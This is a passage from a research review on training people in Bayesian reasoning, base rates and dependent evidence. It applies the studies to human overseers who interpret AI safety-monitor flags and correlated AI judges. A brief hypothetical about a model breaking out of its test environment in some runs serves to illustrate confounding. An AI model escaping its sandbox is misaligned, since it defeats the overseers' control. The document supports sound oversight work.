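Steib and colleagues ran the most careful of the recent trials. They randomly assigned 515 law and medical students to one of four computer courses or to no course. The courses took 32 minutes on average, including an exercise with feedback. One taught the double tree and one the unit square, both with natural frequencies. A third taught natural frequencies without a diagram, and the fourth taught the probability tree that German schools use, with percentages on its branches. Büchter, Eichler and colleagues had developed the first two courses and tried them out on a smaller scale (*How to Train Novices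 in Bayesian Reasoning*, 2022).

The students answered problems before the course, right after it and about eight weeks later. Every problem gave percentages and no diagram, as a real report might, and answers had to be within half a percentage point of the correct one. The subjects included lie detectors, breath tests, facial recognition and plagiarism software. The following scores are estimates from Steib and colleagues' statistical model for a student with average school mathematics grades, starting from 15% in every group.

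| Course | Straight after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Double tree | 72% | 57% |
| Probability tree | 58% | 38% |
| Natural frequencies, no diagram | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square | 54% | 33% |
| No course | 26% | 25% |

Students who took no course still improved by about ten points, perhaps because some of the problems were repeated. The double tree gave students an advantage of 46 points over this group at first and 32 points after eight weeks, so about 70% of the advantage remained. The course in natural frequencies alone gave an advantage of 30 points at first but only 9 after eight weeks.

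The probability tree, which has no counts, did at least as well as natural frequencies without a diagram, which doesn't fit the idea that counts are what makes a lesson last. Students' notes suggest a reason for the difference between the diagrams. Eight weeks later, 50% of those who had learned the double tree still drew it with frequencies, compared with 22% for the unit square. But remembering the diagram wasn't enough, because 78% of the probability-tree group could still draw theirs and most of their answers were wrong.

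The unit square's poor showing surprised Steib and colleagues. *The Impact of Visualizing Nested Sets* (Böcherer-Linder and Eichler, 2017) had found it more helpful than a tree diagram in an experiment with 143 students. Those students were given a finished square, while Steib and colleagues' students had to draw their own. Drawing one to scale is difficult when the base rate is low. If 1 transcript in 100 is bad, the strip for bad transcripts in a square ten centimetres wide is one millimetre across, and at 1 in 1,000 it is a tenth of a millimetre. Tree diagrams avoid this problem because their branches don't have to be drawn to scale.

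Software could draw the diagrams for overseers. Fenwick and colleagues report that when Kunzelmann and colleagues gave advanced medical students diagrams with all the numbers filled in, the students solved 70% to 73% of the problems stated in percentages and 80% of those stated in frequencies. These students already knew a good deal about medical tests, so overseers might do worse.

Mathematical background also affected how much people learned. Students whose school grades were one standard deviation above average gained about 6 points more than average students with natural frequencies alone, and about 10 points more with the unit square. With the double tree, weaker and stronger students gained about equally at first, but the model's estimates suggest that the stronger students had kept more of what they learned by the later test. The medical students in this trial had much better grades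 than the law students, so a lesson that works for medical students may need more practice to work for a mixed group of raters.

### Explanations of a few sentences

Another group of researchers has tried much shorter lessons on a simpler problem. Suppose a survey covered 995 Americans and 5 French people. A participant drawn at random loves wine, often goes on strike and has a full month of paid holiday. Most untrained people say this person is more likely to be French than American.

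In *Adieu Bias* (2024), Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues gave problems of this kind to 147 French speakers. The training group solved three practice problems and after each one read a short explanation that gave the right answer, the usual wrong answer and the reason in plain language. The control group solved the same problems without explanations. In the tests before and after this practice, people first had to answer very quickly while holding something else in memory, which left them little chance to reason. They could then think for as long as they liked and answer again.

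After the explanations, most of the trained group answered correctly on their first, hurried attempt. *Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reported four studies in which the same approach also changed people's first intuitions. Many psychologists had assumed that such lessons instead teach people to catch and correct a bad first impression. Better first intuitions could help raters, who work quickly and may never stop to draw a tree.

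*Boosting Debiasing*, a conference poster by Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), reported that training by animated video improved both hurried and considered answers, and that the improvement was still present after two months. But *Boosting debiasing: Impact of repeated training on reasoning*, which tested repeated sessions on 120 adults, notes that a sizeable group remains biased after a single session.

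Participants in *Adieu Bias* also learned about two other errors, the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone) and falling for a trick arithmetic question. Because the training group received a separate explanation of each error, the experiment can't show whether learning about one helps with the others. A developer who wants raters to avoid several mistakes should assume, for now, that each needs its own lesson.

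A more serious doubt is whether people learned to weigh evidence or just to choose the larger group. In the survey example, the odds are 199 to 1 that a random participant is American. To outweigh that, the description would have to fit French people more than 199 times as well as Americans. A love of wine alone probably doesn't, but all three details together might. The test problems were clearer because each gave only a single trait, such as being strong, for someone drawn from a group such as 996 writers and 4 construction workers. The trait pointed to the smaller group in half of the problems and to the larger group in the other half, but the larger group was always the correct answer.

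Someone who learned only to pick the larger group would therefore get full marks. An overseer with the same habit would declare every flagged transcript harmless. They would be right 85% of the time but miss all 90 of the bad transcripts that the monitor had caught. Anyone using these explanations with overseers would first need to add problems in which the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the base rate.

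Prompting people to think, without teaching them anything, has had a smaller effect. In *Prompting deliberation increases base-rate use*, Obrecht and Chesney (2016) gave 438 students similar problems and asked some of them to rate an argument for following the base rate before they answered. This raised the average answer from 2.57 to 2.91 on a six-point scale where higher scores favoured the base rate, so the average still leaned towards the stereotype. Adding the reason why the base rate mattered made the argument seem stronger but didn't change the answers any further. Rating an argument for the stereotype also moved people towards the base rate, which suggests that most of the effect came from pausing to think.

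Franiatte and colleagues' explanations may have worked better because the researchers told people outright which answer was correct, while Obrecht and Chesney presented theirs as one person's opinion. The two studies also measured different things, so their effect sizes are hard to compare. A checklist prompt to consider the base rate might help raters a little, but these results give no reason to expect it to replace teaching.

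### More than one monitor

Overseers seldom have only one flag to interpret. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) studied problems with several tests or several possible diseases. Fenwick and colleagues report that after a brief lesson on the simplest case, people solved 73% to 81% of the complex ones. People who had learned the formula, or how to translate probabilities, solved 18% to 40%.

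The tree soon becomes too big to draw as monitors are added. With one monitor it ends in four groups, and each further monitor doubles the number. Ten monitors would give 2,048 groups, and twenty would give more than two million. An auditor with results from that many monitors needs a computer, or a few rules for deciding which results to look at first.

With a second monitor, the trainee also needs to know how often the two make the same mistakes, and may not have that number. A second monitor with the same error rates would repeat only about 25 of the first one's 495 false alarms if it were independent, but all of them if it were a copy. The tree shows where this number belongs, but the lesson doesn't provide it.

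### When nobody supplies the base rate

An overseer also usually has no base rate for rare misbehaviour, and so has to guess one before drawing the first branch of the tree. Every test problem in Steib and colleagues' trial included the base rate, which ranged from 0.5% for banned football fans at a stadium to 50% for suspects who knew about a crime. Feufel and colleagues' mushroom problem included it too.

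It's tempting to work backwards from the number of flags. In the transcript example the monitor flags 5.85% of all transcripts. If every transcript were good, it would flag only 5%. The other 0.85 points arise because it flags bad transcripts at a rate of 90% instead of 5%, and dividing this excess by the gap between the two rates gives the base rate:

base rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (hit rate − false alarm rate)

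With the example's figures, this is 0.85 divided by 85, or 1%. But if the true false alarm rate were 5.5% instead of 5%, the same number of flags would imply a base rate of 0.4%. If it were 5.85%, every flag could be a false alarm. Few monitors come with error rates accurate enough for this calculation, and those rates may change when users start asking for different things.

Reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts is more reliable, if the reader can recognise misbehaviour. If 15 out of 100 show misbehaviour, the auditor has a direct estimate of the figure the tree was meant to produce, without using Bayes' rule. This takes a long time when misbehaviour is very rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the auditor would have to read more than 500 flagged transcripts, on average, to find one real case.

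If sampling isn't feasible, the auditor can try several base rates and see how much the answer changes. This is a separate skill, which researchers have begun to measure. In *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations*, 229 student teachers saw a completed diagram and judged how the answer would change if, for example, the false alarm rate went up. Büchter and colleagues' courses also covered this skill, and Fenwick and colleagues note that law and medical students improved at it in the courses' first trial. A course for overseers could build on those exercises by leaving the base rate out of some problems. Trainees would then have to give a range or say which transcripts they would read to find the rate.

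## Experiments on correlation and dependent evidence

A four-cell table is enough to check whether a type of prompt is correlated with a type of misbehaviour. Dependent evidence is harder, and people often mishandle it even when they have all the numbers.

### Forty incidents out of fifty

Suppose an auditor collects the 50 transcripts in which a model broke out of its test environment. In 40 of them, the instructions had told the model that it was in a simulation. To judge whether this message made breakouts more likely, the auditor also needs to count the runs in which nothing went wrong, both with and without the message.

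| Instructions | Broke out | Behaved | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a simulation | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% |
| Did not mention one | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5% |

The model broke out in 5% of runs, both with the message and without it. The message appears in 80% of the transcripts in which the model broke out only because it appears in 80% of all transcripts, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A file of incidents includes only the runs in which the model broke out, so nobody can use it to calculate how often the model breaks out with or without the message.

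Unequal rates can also mislead. In another set of 1,000 runs, the model breaks out 6.5% of the time with the message and 3.5% without it, but some runs are hacking tasks and others are office work.

| Task | With the message | Without the message |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 48 of 600 (8%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Office work | 4 of 200 (2%) | 3 of 150 (2%) |
| All runs | 52 of 800 (6.5%) | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |

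Within each kind of task, the message makes no difference. The testers used it mostly in hacking tasks, which cause more break-outs anyway. The kind of task is a confounding variable, meaning it is linked to both the suspected cause and the effect. An AI tester can usually remove the confounding by running the same tasks again with and without the message, but people who study schools or diseases often can't remove it.

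Lessons about sample size don't seem to teach people to look for confounding. Neilens's trained students were no better than untrained ones at finding design flaws, and one of Fong and colleagues' model answers overlooked a confounding variable. A course for overseers would therefore have to teach confounding separately. School science lessons teach children to avoid it by changing one thing at a time. An auditor who receives finished transcripts can't do that and has to work out what else differed between them, which is harder. Graduate training in research also teaches this skill but takes longer.

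### One number inside three others

The most thorough experiment on dependent evidence is in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, by the economists Enke and Zimmermann (2019). They paid people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but noisy estimate, and the best answer was the average of the four.

In one of the ten tasks the true number was 10, and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. A control group saw these four numbers. The other group saw computer A's 12 and the reports of three intermediaries, each of whom had averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer, so this group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. The instructions explained this, and a diagram on the screen showed which computers' estimates went to each intermediary.

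The average of the four visible numbers is 9.9, but computer A's estimate is included in all four, so it gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The correct method is to first recover the original estimates from the intermediaries' averages. If 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number, that number is 9, and the same step gives 10 and 0 for the other two. The median answer was 9.2 in this group and 8 in the control group.

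Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer on a scale from 0 (correct) to 1 (complete double counting). Over the ten tasks, the median person scored 0.68, compared with 0.05 in the control group. Tripling the payments barely changed the result (0.65), and people did not improve from the first task to the last. In a separate market experiment, the median was still 0.69, even though traders learned the true value after every round.

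Participants differed widely, which the median does not show. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a statistical model with three types of participant. About 14% were nearly correct, 69% were close to complete double counting, and the remaining 17% fell in between, with very erratic answers.

These people could recognise and undo an obvious distortion, but they missed the one caused by overlap between the reports. In another version, the intermediaries passed on separate estimates but multiplied each by 1.5, and nearly everyone corrected for it. In a third, machines added a known constant to the averaged reports. People subtracted the constant but still double counted computer A.

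Enke and Zimmermann then tried to find out where people went wrong. The median score fell to zero with fewer signals and messages, and to 0.02 when tasks with overlapping reports alternated with tasks without overlap, which let people compare the two. Another group got a short hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do and what that implies for their estimates. The hint didn't explain how to solve the problem, yet the median fell to 0.09. It fell to zero when people were told to work out the average of the computers' estimates.

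Most people could therefore do the arithmetic once they saw the need for it. But some still made large errors, so the average score fell only from 0.62 to about 0.25 with the hint and 0.33 with the direct instruction.

This result is encouraging for overseers and also a little misleading. A sentence on the screen achieved most of what a lesson might, but whoever wrote it already knew where the overlap was. An auditor who reads ten safety studies has no diagram showing what they share.

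### Many reports from one expert

The same problem arises with verbal evidence. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 Americans read made-up news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same five articles, except that all the optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side.

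Citing four experts raised confidence in the economy by 15 points out of 100, compared with the group that read one article on each side. Citing one expert four times raised it by 13. People had noticed the repetition, since they could pick out the names of the experts they had read about. In a later experiment, asking participants to identify the experts before they gave their opinion made little difference, with gains of 14 points for four experts and 11 for one. According to Yousif and colleagues, repetition had this effect even right after people had said that independent sources were more believable.

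People may have discounted the repeated expert by as much as a third, but probably not by much more. In the three experiments whose figures are given here or below, the gap between four experts and one repeated expert was 2, 3 and 1 points. Pooling them roughly gives an average gap of 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 5. The upper end of that interval is about a third of the full gain from four experts, which was about 14 points.

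Later studies suggest the illusion depends on what people know about the sources. Four economists may all have used the same government figures, so a reader has some reason to treat them as one source. Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues found that the illusion shrank when they told people how the original sources had used evidence, according to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022). A developer could apply this by listing the data and methods behind each safety study next to its conclusion.

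Yousif and colleagues also found that people did discount repetition when the claim was about something a witness could see directly. People may find it easier to picture three people repeating one witness's story than three people repeating one economist's forecast.

### Seeing the dependence and ignoring it

Other experiments tested whether people who recognise dependence also allow for it. In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) gave 80 people a medical case and a criminal one. In the medical case, a patient had a 10% chance of having a tumour, and both a senior doctor who was right 95% of the time and a novice who was right 80% of the time diagnosed one. The second doctor either had or had not read the first one's report. The criminal case had the same structure.

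If the doctors worked independently, the chance of a tumour is about 89%. If the second doctor copied the first, the chance is 68% when the senior went first and 31% when the novice did. Most real cases would fall in between.

People recognized the difference when asked about it. They rated the second expert's dependence on the first at 46 out of 100 when the second had read the first expert's report, and at 11 otherwise. But their final estimates were 84% and 87%, a gap that chance could explain. People who perceived more dependence revised their estimates less after the second report, but perceived dependence accounted for only 4% of the variation in those revisions.

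A larger study found a similar gap between what people preferred and what they did. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, asked 465 people to investigate a warehouse fire. An expert, Eric, had concluded that it was arson. Participants could choose to hear next from Robert, who had read Eric's report, or Jimmy, who had not. Most preferred Jimmy, except when both men worked for different companies from Eric and used different evidence. But people's beliefs changed by about the same amount whichever report they read.

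This second result may partly reflect the design. Every participant read both reports and, while reading Jimmy's, had to imagine never having seen Robert's. Madsen and colleagues also print an example of the text introducing Jimmy's report, which describes him as having seen Eric's. Unless this is a misprint, some participants had no reason at that point to treat the two men differently.

Findings are mixed. Strittmatter and colleagues cite other experiments in which people placed more value on informants who had no access to each other's opinions. People do sometimes discount dependent evidence, but they often discount it too little.

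### When sharing a source helps

Yousif and colleagues raise an objection to their own first experiment. Journalists are supposed to check their sources, so if four of them cite the same economist, that may be a sign that the economist is good.

Suppose an economist is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or no better than a coin toss, and each journalist, judging separately, is twice as likely to cite a reliable economist as an unreliable one. After one article cites the economist, the forecast has a 77% chance of being right. After four articles cite the same economist, the chance is 88%. If the four articles instead cite four different economists who make the same forecast and whose errors are independent, it is about 99%.

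So people were right to trust the repeated expert more than an expert cited once. Their mistake, if the journalists behaved like this, was to put as much trust in one expert cited four times as in four different experts. However many journalists cite the same economist, the chance that the economist is right can't rise above 90%, because even a reliable economist is right only 90% of the time.

To weaken the objection, Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment with essays about a Swedish tax written by students, who could not have checked their sources' claims. Essays citing the same source still raised confidence by 11 points, compared with 12 points for essays citing separate sources. Students might still choose a well-known foundation over an obscure one, but they are much weaker judges of a source's quality than journalists.

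Sharing information can also make a report more accurate. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2018), in *Integrating dependent evidence*, describe two investigators, Bailey and Campbell, who are investigating a plane crash that was equally likely to be an accident or sabotage. Each alone is wrong 20% of the time. Bailey reads Campbell's report before writing her own. If this halves her error rate to 10% when Campbell is right and doubles it to 40% when Campbell is wrong, her overall error rate falls to 16%, because Campbell is right 80% of the time.

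| What is known | Bailey read Campbell's report | Bailey worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey reports sabotage | 84% | 80% |
| Both report sabotage | 90% | 94% |
| Bailey reports sabotage, Campbell an accident | 60% | 50% |

The percentages give the chance of sabotage. Independence is better only when the two agree. If they disagree, Bailey's report is more convincing than an independent one would be, because she has seen the opposing case and rejected it.

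Pilditch and colleagues asked 200 people which arrangement gave more support to the sabotage theory, and how much they thought Campbell's report would change Bailey's error rate. People tended to avoid dependence even when their own estimates favoured it. With only Bailey's report, their choices matched what their estimates implied 34% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

A lesson that simply taught overseers to distrust shared sources might make this worse. A second reviewer who has read the first one's notes on a suspicious transcript and still disagrees may deserve more attention than one who disagrees without having seen them. A good lesson would need both cases where a shared source makes the second opinion less informative and cases where it makes it more informative.

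### Learning to draw the connections

A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows events and pieces of evidence as nodes, with arrows from causes to effects and probabilities attached. Once a person has entered the probabilities, software calculates how each new piece of evidence changes them. BARD combines such software with short online courses for beginners. A team led from Monash University built it with funding from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body.

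One training problem described in *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) concerns Sam, an Olympic swimmer who takes a drug test. The test gives a positive result for 2% of innocent athletes and misses 5% of cheats. Only 1% of swimmers cheat. A first positive result raises the probability that Sam cheated to 32%, and a second raises it to 96%. Then Sam's doctor confirms that she was taking a rare, permitted medicine that can trigger the test. Because the medicine could explain both positives, the probability falls to 49%.

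The network helps because users have to enter numbers they might otherwise forget. In the frequency-tree exercise, one flag meant a 15% chance that a transcript was bad. If a second monitor has the same error rates and is independent, a second flag raises the chance to 77%. But if the user draws an arrow between the monitors, they must enter how often the second one flags transcripts that the first has already flagged. If it flags 95% of the bad ones and half of the good ones among those, the chance is only 26%.

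In the first trial, Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues gave 29 people up to three and a half hours of training and a version of BARD for individuals (*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, 2020). Another 30 people got up to an hour and a half of general advice on reasoning with probabilities, and a blank Word document. Everyone then spent up to two and a half hours on each of three problems. One of these, about a cyberattack, involved dependent evidence.

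The BARD group earned 48% of the available marks and the control group 32%, a difference of 0.85 control-group standard deviations. On the questions that asked directly for probabilities, the scores were 48% and 20%, a difference of 1.62 standard deviations. These are large gains, though the BARD group still missed more than half of the marks. Cruz and colleagues assigned people to groups by the dates they had signed up for, which is slightly weaker than random assignment.

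The second trial, reported by Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) in *Individuals vs. BARD*, tested the full system. It randomly assigned 256 people to work either in BARD teams or alone with Google's office software. The BARD users took a two-hour online course, and both groups could attend webinars that explained the solutions to earlier problems. The BARD teams did much better on all three problems, with differences of 1.4 to 2.2 on the same measure.

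BARD's advantage was smallest on the cyberattack problem. In the first part, which left out the dependent evidence, teams averaged 5.0 points out of 22 and individuals averaged 2.2. In the second part, which added the dependence, teams averaged 5.4 out of 16 and individuals averaged 3.0. Korb and colleagues had expected BARD's lead to grow in the second part, but they detected no such change. BARD helped people with a problem that contained dependent evidence, but the experiment did not show that it helped them with the dependence itself. About half of the participants had dropped out by then, leaving 21 teams and 23 individuals with complete results.

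Neither trial can separate the effect of the course from the effect of the software. Researchers would need a group that took the course and then worked without BARD, and perhaps another that used BARD without the course. The second trial also compared teams with individuals, and teams often do better whatever tools they use. BARD's report template may also have helped by reminding users to include points that earned marks.

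The second trial's control group comes closest to a test of teaching alone. Its webinars taught pen-and-paper methods, including natural frequencies, that Korb and colleagues considered sufficient to solve every problem exactly. The group still earned only about 17% of the marks, about half of what the first trial's controls had earned without such teaching. The first trial took place in a laboratory and offered bonuses of up to £250, so the comparison doesn't show that the webinars did harm. But it gives no sign that they helped much, and the software probably accounts for a good part of BARD's advantage.

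Nicholson and colleagues argue that drawing a network should also protect people from confounding, because they have to think about what causes what. This is plausible, but the trials had no separate score for avoiding confounding.

### Two models that agree

Overseers increasingly get evidence from AI models. Shi and colleagues measured error correlations of 0.60 for two AI models and 0.41 for a human panel paired with a model. We can use these figures to estimate how much a second opinion adds.

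Suppose each judge is right on 65% of yes-or-no items. If a second judge with independent errors agrees with the first, their shared answer has a 78% chance of being right. If their errors have a correlation of 0.41, the chance is about 71%. At 0.60 it is about 68%, so a second model's agreement would add only three points to the first model's 65%.

The correlation also reduces how many errors people can catch by reading only the items on which two model judges disagree. Both judges would be wrong on 12% of all items if their errors were independent, but on 26% with a correlation of 0.60. A person who read only the disagreements would never see these shared errors. Shi and colleagues chose hard tasks, so the proportion of shared errors would be much smaller in easier work. Their correlations also come from particular judges and tasks, and the errors of other pairs of models could be more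 or less correlated.

The experiments on repeated reports used journalists, students, doctors and investigators as sources, so they can't show how people treat agreement between AI models. People may see two chatbots from different companies as separate experts, although the companies may have trained them on much of the same text. Or they may suspect that all chatbots are alike and give little weight to a second opinion. Either reaction would be reasonable for some pairs of models and wrong for others, and users have no easy way to tell which.

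### Noticing, estimating and calculating

Enke and Zimmermann's results suggest that noticing the dependence is harder than calculating its effect. A hint with no mathematics removed most of the typical person's error. But their task was unusual because the diagram showed exactly how much the reports overlapped, so anyone who noticed the overlap could correct for it with simple arithmetic.

Strittmatter and colleagues' participants noticed the dependence between the experts but didn't allow for it. To do so, they would also have had to estimate how much one expert had influenced the other. Their answers about the experts' likely errors implied some influence even when the second expert had never seen the first one's report. When Strittmatter and colleagues entered those answers into Bayesian networks, the results didn't distinguish dependent from independent experts either, because the software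 couldn't correct for the participants' mistaken estimates.

Korb and colleagues report that people struggled to combine dependent evidence in the cyberattack problem even when they had precise figures. Suitable software can do the calculation, so for an auditor who has it, noticing the dependence is the harder step, and estimating its strength may be harder still. The BARD trials did not test such estimation, because the problems supplied all the probabilities.

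There is much less evidence on teaching people about dependence than on teaching them about sampling and base rates, which several teams have studied by comparing trained people with untrained ones. The main support comes from two trials of one software system, run by overlapping teams, and only one problem in each trial focused on dependence. Neither trial tested whether people could still handle dependent evidence once they no longer had the software.

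## Whether training lasts and carries over to other settings

An auditor might take a lesson in March and need it in May, for evidence that looks nothing like the examples. Fong and colleagues tested people on sample size straight after the lesson. Later studies on base rates followed people for weeks, but tested them on the same kind of textbook problem as the training. Real work involves both a delay and a change of subject, and people who can apply a lesson after either one alone may not be able to apply it after both.

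### Two weeks after a lesson about sports

Fong and Nisbett studied this combination in *Immediate and Delayed Transfer of Training Effects in Statistical Reasoning* (1991), an experiment with 231 students. The trained students spent 15 minutes on a booklet that taught the law of large numbers through worked examples. The examples were all about sports for some students and all about ability testing for others. The students then solved new problems about the subject they had studied or about the other one, immediately or two weeks later.

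On the immediate test, the subject of the training examples made no difference. Students who had read examples about sports, for instance, did as well on ability testing problems as students who had read examples about ability testing. Two weeks later, trained students had kept their gain in the subject of their examples, with an effect size of 1.04 compared with untrained students, but their gain in the other subject had shrunk to 0.44. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 85% of untrained students in the subject of the examples and about 67% in the other.

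Fong and Nisbett found little support for the explanation that the original transfer came from students recalling an example and copying its solution to each new problem. Their memory measures suggested that students retained knowledge of the rule, and that remembering the details of the examples contributed little.

Fong and Nisbett argue that students could still know the rule yet fail to use it on a new subject because examples also teach people to think about a particular subject statistically. Someone who has worked through problems about athletes learns to treat a match as one sample of how the athlete might perform. Just after the lesson, the rule is fresh enough for people to do the same with subjects the lesson didn't cover. Two weeks later, they still do it easily with athletes, but may not think of an exam as a sample.

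Some of the delayed gain may depend on people knowing what the researchers want. Students who return to an experiment two weeks after a statistics lesson can guess that the problems are related to the lesson. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, cite both of Fong's studies to support the general criticism that early training often failed to carry over unless it was extensive or people knew they were being tested.

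In *Statistical Reasoning*, Ploger and Wilson (1991) accepted that the training had produced a statistically significant improvement, but objected that most students still did not apply the rule to the problems afterwards.

A large effect size is compatible with this. Suppose 10% of untrained people apply the rule to some problem, and that whether a person applies it depends on skill, which follows a bell curve. A gain of 1.04 standard deviations would raise the share to about 40%, and a gain of 0.44 would raise it to 20%. Fong and Nisbett wanted to know whether people can learn an abstract rule, and a rise from 10% to 40% is good evidence that they can. But 40% would not be enough for a developer who needs most of its auditors to notice a small sample.

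### A telephone call about sports

People at work get no booklet telling them that a statistical rule might help. In their 1986 study, Fong and colleagues tried to recreate this situation with 193 men taking an introductory statistics course at the University of Michigan. They telephoned a randomly chosen half of the men in the first week of term and the other half in the last. The caller said she was conducting a campus survey of opinions on sports, and began with real opinion questions, such as what colleges should do about recruiting violations. None of the students voiced suspicion.

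One later question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that his exceptional first year was partly luck. The share of students who answered this way rose from 16% at the start of term to 37% at the end. Another question was why the best batting average after two weeks is around .450, when no player has ever kept that up for a whole season. Statistical answers to this question rose from 50% to 70%.

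The share of students who gave a good statistical answer rose from about 2% to 14% on the first question and from 12% to 35% on the second. So what students learned carried over to a conversation that had no apparent connection with the course, but most still did not give a good statistical answer to either question.

Answers to the other two questions did not improve. In one, students had to say whether the better of two squash players should choose a one-point or a five-point tie-breaker. (Five is better, because luck matters less over more points.) In the other, they had to criticise a large study of whether marriage harms athletes' performance. Fong and colleagues had no explanation for this. The squash question may be the most relevant of the four to overseers, because students had to decide how much evidence to collect, whereas in the two baseball questions they had to explain something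 that had already happened.

The students had also taken a whole term of statistics, and the second round of calls came while they were still enrolled. The survey shows that people can use statistics without a prompt, but not how long they keep doing so or whether a 15-minute booklet would have had the same effect.

### A course and its students sixteen months later

Much longer follow-ups are rare. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, compared 113 students in a one-term critical thinking course with 284 in other philosophy courses. Two of the five rules taught in the course are relevant to overseers' work. One is that a correlation alone does not establish a cause. The other, regression to the mean, is that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. For example, when a red-teamer retests only the attacks that worked best,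 their success rates will usually fall, even if nobody has changed the model.

The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who blames a pimple on yesterday's chocolate bar, and asked the students to commit to the rule. For the rest of the term, students met harder cases in which they had to notice for themselves which rule applied. The teacher mixed problems on different rules, so students could not tell which rule to use from the week's topic.

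In the tests, students read some facts and a conclusion, and rated how much reason the facts gave to accept it, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). In one problem, a country passes an anti-crime law, crime falls by 3% in two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. Lower ratings were better. The averages below are for the 94 students (28 trained and 66 untrained) who also answered new problems 16 months after the course.

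| Rule | Group | Before | End of course | 16 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation and cause | Trained | 4.54 | 2.32 | 3.39 |
| Correlation and cause | Untrained | 4.32 | 4.26 | 4.98 |
| Regression to the mean | Trained | 4.75 | 2.04 | 3.18 |
| Regression to the mean | Untrained | 4.75 | 4.86 | 4.25 |

At 16 months, the trained group had kept about four-fifths of its advantage on correlation and cause (an effect size of about 0.97), but less than two-fifths of its advantage on regression (about 0.64). Both effects are still large by the standards of this research.

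Students had chosen their own courses, and only about a quarter of them answered the last survey. Each test had only one problem per rule, and the format never changed, so students who recognised it might have remembered that the conclusions were usually bad. To check for this, Bishop, Feltz and Conway included two problems in which the facts supported the conclusion. Trained students mostly accepted these, but after 16 months they rated the sound causal argument at 3.68, compared with 4.17 for the untrained group. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, a little of the overcorrection seen in lessons on sample size can last for more than a year.

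### Two years of graduate school

Longer training may show what a short lesson lacks. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (1988), Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett tested graduate students at the University of Michigan when they arrived and again two years later. The questions covered the law of large numbers, regression and confounding, in both scientific and everyday settings. Psychology and medical students improved substantially on these questions, while law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. Students in all four fields became slightly better at verbal reasoning.

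Practice with the test does not explain the gains. Lehman and colleagues gave it twice, about six weeks apart, to 129 other medical students, who scored no higher the second time. Growing older doesn't explain the gains either, since the law and chemistry students aged just as much. However, people who choose psychology may be more ready to learn this kind of reasoning. The samples were also small, with only 24 psychology students and 18 chemistry students taking both tests.

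A comparison of first-year and third-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggests that the effect of statistical training depends on how students use it. In the social branches of psychology, first-year students got 41% of the questions right and third-year students got 64%. In branches closer to biology, which also teach statistics, third-year students did no better than first-year students. Lehman and colleagues think this is because social psychologists routinely apply statistical rules to ordinary human behaviour. However, each group had fewer than 20 students.

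The medical students' experience is closer to that of overseers. Their formal statistics training came largely from a pamphlet, but their teachers kept asking them to reason about uncertain cases, told them tests' false positive and false negative rates, and asked whether a particular test was worth paying for. An auditor could get similar practice from daily work if someone asked such questions about each monitor and evaluation. Two years of such training still left many mistakes, since even the best group in Los Angeles got more than a third of the questions wrong.

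### Games, videos and a racing team

Most of the recent research on lasting effects has used video games, many of them aimed at biases that matter to intelligence analysts. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues compared two games with instructional videos on the same biases. The games, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced every bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced every bias by at least 19% at both times.

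A single video therefore had a lasting effect, which is useful for developers who can't afford to make a game. One of the biases was representativeness, where people judge how likely something is by how typical it looks and so ignore base rates and sample size. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) report in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* that the game reduced this bias more than the video did at first, but not after 12 weeks.

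Sellier and colleagues then tested whether one of the games would affect a decision that nobody had connected with the game. The players, graduate business students in Paris, spent 80 to 100 minutes as amateur detectives looking for a missing neighbour. Between episodes, the game taught them to look for evidence that could prove an idea wrong. In one exercise, a cake made with three unusual ingredients, including honey, had turned out well. To find out whether the honey was responsible, players had to replace it and keep the other two the same, which is the standard way to remove confounding.

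Students did an unannounced exercise in one of their ordinary courses, some before playing the training game and others after. Each had to decide, as head of a motor racing team, whether to race on a cold day. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and a second showed the temperatures of races without a failure. The first graph alone looks inconclusive, but the two together show that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold. An auditor who has only a file of incidents faces the same problem, because the file leaves out the cases in which nothing went wrong.

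In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 72% of the 108 untrained students wrongly chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 trained students. The difference is 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 24. Trained students were therefore about 19% less likely to race, which is the figure in the journal's current abstract. An earlier version gave 29%, which does not match the percentages.

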